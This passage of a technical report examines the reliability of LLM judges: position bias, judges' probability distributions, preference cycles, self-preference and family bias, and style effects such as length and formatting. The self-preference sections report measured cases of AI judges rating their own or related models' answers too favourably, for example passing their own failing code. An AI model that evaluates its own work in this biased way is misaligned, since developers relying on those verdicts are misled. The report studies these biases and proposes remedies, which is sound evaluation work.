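If the judge gives one independent verdict in each order, both verdicts favour A with probability 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.31, and both favour B with probability 0.23 × 0.60 = 0.14. The verdicts conflict in the remaining 55% of cases.

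Position bias causes less of this disagreement than it may seem. Without it (b = 0), A would win 60% of the time in either order, and two independent verdicts would still conflict 48% of the time. Because the judge's verdicts on this pair vary even when the order stays the same, a swap test needs a repeat test alongside it.

Subtracting the repeat test's disagreement rate from the swap test's understates position bias when a judge is this random. Two verdicts on the same prompt differ 36% of the time if A comes first and 48% if it comes second, an average of 42%. Swapping the order adds only about 13 points to that average, although moving A to second place lowers its chance of winning by 37 points. (The increase equals the square of the difference in probability, and 0.37² is about 0.13.) If a judge always repeats its verdict, there is nothing to subtract. The judges of 2026 are much closer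 to that case, so their low figures are probably not far off.

The model also shows why position bias affects close pairs most. If q rises to 2 while b stays at 0.8, A wins 94% of the time when shown first and 77% when shown second, and the two verdicts conflict in 26% of cases. If a judge always gave the more probable verdict, swapping the order would change its verdict on every pair with a quality gap smaller than b and on no pair with a larger gap.

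### What the remedies cost and leave uncorrected

A fixed order is the worst design. In this example, a developer who always lists the new chatbot's answer first would measure a 77% win rate for it, even though its true win rate is 60%. The table compares four better options.

| Remedy | Calls per pair | Result in the example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, chosen at random | 1 | A wins 58% | Each verdict still depends on the order |
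| Both orders, half a win for each verdict | 2 | A scores 0.58 on average | Conflicts give no winner |
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 2 | A wins 31%, B wins 14%, 55% tie | Unstable pairs look like equal ones |
| Both orders, average the verdict probabilities | 2, with access to probabilities | A wins every time | Errors that don't depend on order |

Randomizing the order of the answers is enough for many rankings. It removes the advantage of either position on average, but the added noise lowers A's win rate from 60% to 58%, so a developer needs about a third more comparisons to detect the difference.

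If the aim is to rank models, judging a pair in both orders is often a poor use of the second call, because the judge usually picks the same answer again. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, changes its preferred answer on 10% of pairs after a swap, and prefers model A's answer on 55% of the rest. Judging two questions once each, with the answers in random order, then gives a win rate with a little over half the variance of judging one question in both orders, though the extra question requires generating new answers. A second call in the other order is much more useful for a decision about one particular pair.

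Half a win for each verdict and a tie for each conflict give the same win rate, as long as a tie counts as half a win. If the developer excludes the ties, A's win rate jumps to 69%. In the model, that figure contains no position bias at all, because the bias cancels when the two verdicts agree:

odds of A winning both to B winning both = exp(q+b) × exp(q−b) = exp(2q)

With q = 0.4, the odds are 2.2 to 1, and q is half their natural logarithm. This works only if the two verdicts are independent and the pairs are equally close, so it's better for understanding an inflated win rate than for correcting one.

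Averaging the probabilities gives A 0.58, which is above one half, so A wins without relying on chance. The gain in accuracy may be small in practice. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two orders for their typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. A swap also can't correct a judge's factual errors or its bias toward long answers.

Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests of irrelevant changes, such as swapping the answers or adding a claim about what other people prefer. These changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Running the judge again with the answers swapped only when its first verdict is doubtful would catch many of the reversals with far fewer calls.

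### Reading probabilities instead of a single verdict

Before a language model writes the letter A or B, it assigns a probability to each. The usual procedure keeps the letter and discards the probabilities, so a judge that favours A by 51% to 49% looks the same as one that is certain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests ways of using the whole distribution.

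In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B explained its reasoning and then chose A, B or a tie, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods can differ only on pairs where the verdicts disagree, so the probabilities contained useful information about which preference was stronger even when the verdicts conflicted. The comparison somewhat favors the second method, because a tie earned half a point and the first method turned many conflicts into ties.

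Once a judge's written reasoning favors A, the judge assigns A a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning in another run would have favored B, so the probability from one run can hide the inconsistency. For GPT-4o, the spread of the verdict distribution on RewardBench was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.2% to 68.6%. All the judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

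The sample prompt needs its lists of points and errors, so a developer who uses it can't drop the reasoning. Running the prompt several times and counting the verdicts gives a rough estimate of the same probabilities. This also works with providers that don't reveal probabilities.

Reading a judge's probabilities too early makes its verdicts less consistent than letting it finish its reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied a common shortcut, in which software compares the probabilities of A and B at the start of the reply. On 12% to 49% of pairs from JudgeBench, three small Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict. On 924 such pairs, the shortcut favored a different answer after the order was swapped 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply. In nearly all of the shortcut's reversals,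 it picked whichever answer came first.

The shortcut changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were already close to guessing on the affected pairs. It mainly misleads people measuring position bias. No judge had more than 8 billion parameters, and the problem showed up clearly only in the Qwen3 family. Still, Villuri and colleagues recommend counting how often the model's most likely first word is a verdict, which takes almost no extra work.

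### Why a ranked rubric may be more exposed

None of these experiments used a rubric that puts truthfulness first. Position may matter more under such a rubric, because the lower criteria decide only pairs that have tied on truthfulness, which are already close in one important respect, and because choices in TradeoffBench followed position when each answer led on the same number of criteria.

The other reason is that position bias can wrongly break such a tie. Suppose two answers deserve the same truthfulness grade, but in 20% of prompts the judge grades the first-listed answer one grade too high. If this happens independently in each order, truthfulness stays tied in both orders in 64% of cases. In 4%, the judge picks opposite winners on truthfulness. In the other 32%, it picks a winner on truthfulness in one order and goes on to count errors in the other. The overall verdicts may still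 agree by chance, so a swap test that compares only the final letters will miss some of these cases.

It is better to compare the grades for each criterion across the two orders. If the orders give opposite winners on truthfulness, it is reasonable to treat the answers as tied on that criterion, because the difference between them is apparently smaller than the effect of position. But the verdict then depends on the lower criteria, so a person should look at the pair if the question is medical or legal. If one order gives a tie and the other a winner, a few more runs can show which result is typical.

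Averaging the grades would bring back the problem that decimal grades rarely tie, unless the program rounds the average to a whole number. In Wang and colleagues' tests of single-answer scoring without written reasoning, the unrounded average was more accurate than the most probable grade in all four comparisons, and the rounded average was more accurate in three.

### Position effects inside the rubric

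Grading each answer separately removes any effect of the order of the answers, but the judge could still be biased by the order of the possible grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats grading as a multiple-choice question. Six open-weight judges graded single answers from 1 to 5, using ten orderings of the grade descriptions that put each grade in each position equally often. Without a position effect, a judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

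On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B instead chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose almost evenly. Position bias was usually smaller with three or five grades than with two or nine, which slightly supports using five grades, as the sample prompt does.

Moving a criterion within the list of criteria changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and by 0.8 points in the worst case. Shifts this large are a concern when a difference of one grade in truthfulness can decide which answer wins.

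When each question had four candidate answers, averaging over ten arrangements of the grades instead of using the standard one also changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of questions. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, since a judge that gives an answer the same whole-number grade every time will often give two answers the same score, while averaging ten varied grades seldom will.

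Telling the judge to ignore the order of the grades made almost no difference, but adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the effect of order by about a third. Randomly varying the order worked as well as a carefully balanced design. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Both answers in a pairwise prompt share one list of grades, so a bias toward one position in the list may partly cancel out, though it can still turn a real difference into a tie.

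### Cycles, and scores that contradict verdicts

Position bias alone can produce a cycle. If a judge always picks the first-listed answer, and the prompts list A before B, B before C, and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Tie margins can also produce a cycle, even without any bias, as explained in the rubric section.

In *TrustJudge*, the judge Llama 3.1 70B scored answers and also compared them in pairs, and the two results clashed for 23.3% of pairs. A pair clashes if the judge prefers the lower-scoring answer, or if it prefers either answer when their scores are equal, which is common on a five-point scale. *TrustJudge* reduced clashes to 14.9% by having the judge score out of 100 and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

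The same judge gave inconsistent preferences in 15.2% of the sets of answers that the researchers checked. In most of these sets, the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred one of A and C to the other. True cycles were less common. The procedure created some of the ties because it recorded one whenever swapping the order of two answers led to conflicting verdicts. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict cut the rate of inconsistency to 4.4%. Accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 6.9 points across models of different sizes, but even breaking ties at random would have raised it somewhat, because a tie counted as an error whenever the reference named a winner.

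*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to at least one cycle, which can be large even if few verdicts break the ranking. If seven answers are perfectly ranked except that the last one beats the first, a chain of wins leads from every answer back to itself, so the measure gives 100%. Yet only one of the 21 verdicts is out of place, and only 5 of the 35 possible sets of three answers form a cycle.

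Yu and colleagues trained a smaller judge on a set of verdicts after removing those that caused cycles. Its non-transitivity was 50.5%, compared with 64.3% for one trained on the full set, but its agreement with human raters was only 0.6 points higher. A judge can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate, because even a rule like always choosing the longer answer would produce no cycles.

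Cycles still help identify questions on which a judge is unreliable. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter judge compare 20 models on MT-Bench questions and on paraphrases of them. They counted the cycles of three or four models for each wording. Wordings with more cycles gave rankings further from those of a public leaderboard based on human votes.

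Huang and colleagues then kept only the less cyclic half of the wordings in each category. With GPT-5 as judge, the average rank correlation with the leaderboard rose from about 0.86 to 0.89, and with the smaller judge from about 0.83 to 0.86. The filter helped in five of the eight categories for each judge, and a simple count of wins did better in some of the others. The filter also requires comparing every pair of models on each wording, which means 190 comparisons per wording for 20 models. A team that compares only two versions of a chatbot has to rely on swaps and repeats, because a cycle needs at least three answers.

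## Self-preference: does a judge favour its own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer beyond what the answer's quality warrants. A judge that always chose its own answer would still pass every swap and repeat test. Unwarranted favouritism is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer when that answer is better, and the verdict looks the same either way.

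### Why a judge's win rate for itself misleads

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer. This rate needs a baseline, such as how often other judges pick that answer. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered 500 difficult prompts and then judged the answers, including their own. The small model GLM-4-flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the other judges gave it 18%. GPT-4o gave itself 26%, while the others gave it 42%. So not every model overrates itself, although the other nine judges could also be wrong.

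In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed that models favour their own answers because they recognise them. They had models such as GPT-4 compare news summaries the models had written with summaries by other models and by people, and tested whether the models could tell which were their own. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, add that fine-tuning strengthened both the recognition and the preference. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* points out that these early tests did not check how often a model's own summary was the better one.

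Questions with checkable answers can show whether a judge's preference for its own answer is justified. If the judge's solution to a mathematics problem is wrong and the rival's is right, a vote for its own solution isn't justified. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions to test this in 2025. They found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better, but that judges also voted for their own answers when those were wrong.

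Open questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a panel of three models unrelated to the judges being tested: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its *DBG score* is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% and the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which suggests that it underrated its own answers, if anything. The rival model, acting as judge, gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' judgements without the panel would have suggested self-preference.

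The panel is a rough substitute for human annotators. On 100 pairs, the panel gave the stronger of two models a win rate of 66% and the annotators gave it 63%, but the two agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

By the DBG score, small models appeared to favour their own answers much more than large ones did. Against answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that developers should use larger judges. That may be good advice for other reasons, but a small model can get a very high DBG score without favouring its own answers.

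### How bad judging imitates self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* splits the bias that the DBG score measures into two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

*Acc* is the share of comparisons in which an answer key or a panel rates the judge's own answer as better. *ILSP* (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and *LSP* (legitimate self-preference) is the same probability when its own answer is better. The product (1 − *Acc*) × *ILSP* therefore measures how often the judge wrongly votes for its own answer, and *Acc* × (1 − *LSP*) measures how often it wrongly votes against it.

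Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 60% of comparisons, it votes for its inferior answers 40% of the time, and it votes for its better answers 80% of the time. Then

Bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 − 0.12 = +0.04

The judge's verdicts give its own answers a win rate of 64%, when the correct rate is 60%. The gap is only 4 points, even though 28% of the verdicts are wrong, because errors for and against its own answers mostly cancel out. The study therefore concentrates on ILSP.

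If a judge chooses between answers at random, ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, and the formula gives a bias of 0.5 − Acc. A weak model whose answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons would then get a bias of +42 points, about the DBG score of the smallest Qwen model. A strong model that also chose at random would seem biased against itself.

ILSP has a similar weakness. A judge tends to give inferior answers to questions it finds hard, and judges are poor at comparing answers to questions they cannot answer. Some of its votes for its own wrong answers are therefore bad guesses, which it might have made whoever wrote the answers.

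The study uses a control to measure those guesses. When the judge's own answer to a question is worse than a rival's, the study replaces it with a third model's answer that is also worse than the rival's. The judge then compares two answers it did not write, and the difficulty of the question is unchanged. If the judge votes for its own inferior answer with probability 0.40 and for the third model's with probability 0.35, only the extra 5 percentage points can be self-preference. When several models fail on the same question, the study averages over them, and it runs every comparison in both orders.

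The researchers applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, covering nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed self-preference at or below the baseline. On the news summaries from the 2024 self-recognition work, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had voted for their own inferior summaries almost half the time. After the control, their self-preference was about 20 points below zero, meaning they accepted other models' inferior summaries more readily than their own.

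The control also reversed the ranking by size. On the same Qwen comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter model voted for its inferior answers 49.8% of the time, which did not exceed the baseline. The 14-billion model did so only 24.9% of the time, but that was 9.2 points above the baseline. The 32-billion model exceeded the baseline by 11.9 points. Larger judges made fewer mistakes about their own answers, but more of those mistakes seem to have depended on who wrote the answer.

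### What remained when judges compared truthfulness

The most relevant results for a rubric that puts truthfulness first come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Judges saw two answers and had to choose the more truthful one.

| Judge | Comparisons its own answer should have lost | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
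| Qwen2.5-7B | 441 | 38.4% | 11.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 559 | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 283 | 28.9% | 12.3 points |

The effect shrank by about two thirds but stayed highly significant for all three judges. This was the smallest average reduction on any of the tasks. The choice of judges partly explains this, since the same three also kept a larger than usual share of their self-preference on general instructions. Still, asking about truth instead of overall quality did not eliminate the bias.

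An excess of 11.7 points matters more for a single verdict than for a ranking. If 40% of a judge's answers deserve to lose, the excess adds about 4.7 points to the win rate the judge gives itself. That is roughly the margin of error on 500 questions, so it could change the result of a close comparison between two models but not a lopsided one.

These figures have limitations. The "inferior" answers on TruthfulQA are those that the DBG panel voted against, but the panel's three language models may share a misconception that the question was designed to draw out. Chen and colleagues' check against human annotators used general instructions, not TruthfulQA. Two answers that lose to the same rival may not be equally bad, although across the study the stand-in models' win rates were close to those of the judges they replaced. The judges are also small models from 2024.

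The excess may arise without the judge recognising its own writing, because a model that treats a false claim as true is likely both to write it and to accept it when judging. The study partly tested this on questions with checkable answers, by using only stand-in answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. The average excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, which fits this explanation, but it hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B and rose for Llama-3.3-70B.

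The sample prompt is exposed to this problem. If the judge also wrote one of the answers, that answer will have the same gaps as the judge's list of main points. It will therefore tend to get a high truthfulness grade, even if the author's name is hidden and the judge can't identify its own work. Giving the judge a reference answer helps with this.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The bias is how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given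 answer in both orders when neither was its own.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%, the strongest bias against itself in the study. Seven models were poor at telling even very good answers from very bad ones, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured themselves and four clearly favoured others.

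"Equal" here means that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini judged the answers equal. A judge with different taste might rate its own answers higher than they do, since it wrote them to suit that taste. Whether this should count as bias depends on the criterion. A difference in taste about style is hard to call an error, but when judges disagree about which answer is more truthful, at least one of them is wrong.

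Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used objective requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failing answers, divided by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so a large ratio can come from a few errors, and some of its failures may have been unusually hard to spot. But when they compared only answers that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, while the easiest group showed no self-preference.

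The same judges behaved differently on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no self-preference there. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Together with Yang and colleagues' result, this means a developer can't describe a model as overrating or underrating its own answers in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated its own code, showed no self-preference on medical advice and underrated its own answers to everyday questions.

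On HealthBench, self-preference was weaker for criteria about accuracy than for those about communication or when to refer someone to emergency care. This is mildly encouraging for this report's rubric, which considers truth before helpfulness. However, self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault and deduct points if the answer has it. The rubric's second criterion, untruthful content, is negative in this sense because the judge has to list an answer's errors, and it may be more likely to overlook them in its own answer.

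Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was significantly worse when judges compared two answers than when they graded one answer at a time. They tested this only on open-weight models with the simpler instructions, but the result is another reason to have the judge grade each answer in a separate call and let a program compare the grades.

### What a label does

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose from the same set of sentences, so a judge could not recognise its own selections by their wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7.

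Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections near the top. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

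The prompt then labelled selections as either the judge's own or another language model's work, and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

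The judges scored selections one at a time for qualities such as originality, so the effect may differ in size for pairwise verdicts on truth. In a second test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores slightly but lowered scores for feasibility. Most judge prompts already hide who wrote each answer, but a system that has a model draft an answer and then review "your previous answer" applies the "own" label.

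### Models of the same family and models trained on the judge's answers

A developer who avoids using a model to judge itself may still use a closely related model as the judge. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on code, GPT-5 marked failing answers from the related model GPT-oss-120B as passing about 12 times as often as failing answers from unrelated models. When the two Claude models judged each other, the ratios were 1.6 and 1.7.

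*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same tendency in medicine. Eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so the study can't separate a preference for the judge's own answer from a preference for the other answer from its family. When asked only for an overall ranking, without the five written criteria, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

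Self-preference should be tested by comparing different judges' votes on the same answer, because a judge may often vote for its own family simply because that family's answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore compares the support an answer gets from the judge in its own family with the support it gets from other judges. Every family tested got more support from its own judge. Changing which families were on the judging panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between families.

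The study partly explains the family preference by familiarity, since language models assign higher probabilities to familiar text. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, though a significant part remained. Pombal and colleagues found less support for the familiarity explanation. In their data, a judge's belief about authorship made a larger difference. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. This comparison may exaggerate the role of recognition, since a judge might be more likely to claim a text it already thinks is good.

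*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) points out that family preference is measurable only when exactly one of the two answers comes from the judge's family. If a team compares two versions of a chatbot built on the same model as the judge, both answers benefit and most of the effect should cancel. The preference matters much more when the team compares that chatbot with a competitor's.

Models can also be related through their training data, because many developers train a model on answers written by a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge that wrote those answers, or is related to the model that did, may give the trained model higher scores than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. This is harder to avoid than self-preference, because developers often don't publish where their training data came from. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably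 related to some degree through training data. A judge from a different company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

### Which remedies help

Telling the judge to be fair is the easiest remedy and seems to be the worst. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, and added a reminder about self-preference to the prompt. The reminder corrected none of the undeserved votes and reversed most of the correct ones.

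Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects on self-preference. In Yang and colleagues' tests it sometimes increased self-preference slightly. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* the controlled excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, but on mathematics it was above 18 points for two Qwen models, one of which had shown no excess without reasoning. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differed a lot in size. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1 to 1.6. The ratio can rise even if the judge makes fewer mistakes about its own answers, as long as it improves more on other models' answers. Reasoning is worth having because it makes verdicts more accurate, but developers shouldn't rely on it to remove self-preference.

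Asking for a separate choice on each criterion looks more useful. Yang and colleagues had four strongly self-preferring judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but by 70% for one judge, so the other three must have improved much less. The sample prompt also asks for a verdict on each criterion first, which may bring some of the same benefit.

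Rewording both answers removes clues about who wrote them. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite pairs of answers in one common style, and the DBG score of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But a rewrite can also drop a qualification or add an error, a serious risk when truthfulness comes first. For this rubric, it is safer to have an unrelated model turn each answer into a plain list of claims and have the judge grade the first two criteria from those lists. The judge would still need the original text to grade helpfulness. Neither method helps if the judge's own answer contains a false claim that the judge would also grade as true.

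Steering vectors, the adjustments to a model's internal activity described earlier, had the largest effect. The best vectors in *Breaking the Mirror* reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for its own answers. But even the vector with the fewest side effects overall reversed about half of the judge's correct verdicts. In the worked example above, the judge wrongly chose its own answer in 16 comparisons out of 100, rightly chose it in 48 and rightly chose the rival's in 24. At the reported rates, steering would correct about 16 verdicts and spoil about 35, while fine-tuning on examples of good and bad verdicts would correct about 8 and spoil about 7. The experiment covered only one small model on one task.

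The default judge should be a capable model from a family that wrote neither answer. This avoids self-preference in the ordinary sense and costs nothing extra. If no such model is available, or if it is unclear which models were trained on which others' answers, a panel is the next best choice. Pombal and colleagues had the largest judge from each of five families vote on whether code passed its tests. The table gives the self-preference ratio for each judge alone and for the panel's majority vote on the same model's answers.

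| Model | Judging itself alone | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel helped most where the bias was worst, but it still passed failing code from GPT-5 four times as often as failing code from unrelated models. This is partly because judges from different families make some of the same mistakes. Even among requirements that every model's answer had failed, the judges agreed more often than chance about which ones to pass. On the simpler instructions, the panel's improvements were too small to be statistically clear.

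Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all ten judges. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts. They acknowledge that the method will reinforce any bias most judges share and can make the best judges slightly worse.

With a ranked rubric, a panel also has to decide what to vote on. Suppose three judges compare A and B as follows:

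| Judge | Truthfulness | Untruthful content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A |
| Second | tie | A | A |
| Third | tie | B | B |

If the panel votes on the overall verdict, A wins two to one. If it votes on each criterion, truthfulness is a tie, two to one, and B wins on untruthful content. Voting by criterion is probably better. When only one judge in three grades the answers differently on truthfulness, a grading error is a likely explanation. Self-preference is also likely if that judge is related to the model that wrote A. A vote on overall verdicts would let that one grade override the panel's result on the second criterion.

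## Altered-answer experiments: length, style and confident tone

A judge with no connection to either answer may still prefer one for its style. Experimenters test this by changing one surface feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, while keeping its claims the same. They then check whether the verdict on the pair changes. As in the swap tests, they also repeat the original prompt.

An experiment that alters only one of the two answers can miss a bias. If a judge penalizes padding, padding the worse answer won't change its verdict, so experimenters can detect the bias only by padding the better one. CALM, an earlier set of bias tests, pads only the worse answer, so Lukassen and colleagues padded each answer in turn. They did the same with invented citations. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, minus the number that changed when the comparison was simply repeated.

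| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Fake citation on worse answer | Fake citation on better answer | Emotional tone on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 32 | 29 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 9 | 35 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 35 |
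| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 35 |

The padding tests used 500 pairs. The other tests used 150 pairs each, with three citations or four tones per answer.

### Length

Padding the worse answer raised its share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts by 13 points, which fits the reputation for favoring longer answers that judges acquired in 2023 and 2024. The five judges from 2026 penalized padding, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. Padding the better answer lowered its share of their verdicts by 10 to 19 points.

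This may not be a mistake. Both answers in these pairs reach the right result and are meant to be equally complete. The better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent, and redundant sentences reduce that advantage.

Judges from a year earlier were divided over whether they favored longer answers. Sadman Kabir Soumik (2026), in a second paper called *Judging the Judges*, reports tests run between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average, and five judges compared each original with its expansion. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores may not differ from zero. In addition, 16 of the expansions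 came out shorter than the original.

In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the longer, more complete version 88% to 100% of the time, so even those that favoured filler could identify a complete answer.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found almost no length bias. The largest value was 0.010. Their measure uses the difference in length between two answers and isn't comparable with Soumik's score, and they warn against applying the result to other rubrics or tasks. As with position bias, a developer has to test the judge and prompt they use.

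### Formatting, citations and emotional tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. For each of 50 questions, the judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The score for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If a judge never declares a tie, +0.76 means it picks markdown 88% of the time.

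Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so some of this preference may be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs without knowing in advance which side would have the markdown. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to random. The judges' preference was strongest on mathematics and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. This is a problem for a rubric about truth, because developers will mostly apply it to factual questions.

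Invented citations now count against an answer. When Lukassen and colleagues added one to the better answer, its share of the verdicts fell by 32 to 39 points with the judges from 2026, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had slightly favoured answers with citations. But some of the invented citations were absurd. One, in an answer about the life of a bird, credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about birds leaving the nest. A judge that recognises a fabricated source has found a false claim, which the rubric's second criterion requires it to penalise. This result doesn't show that judges distrust citations in general, since the research answers in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* gained from more varied citations.

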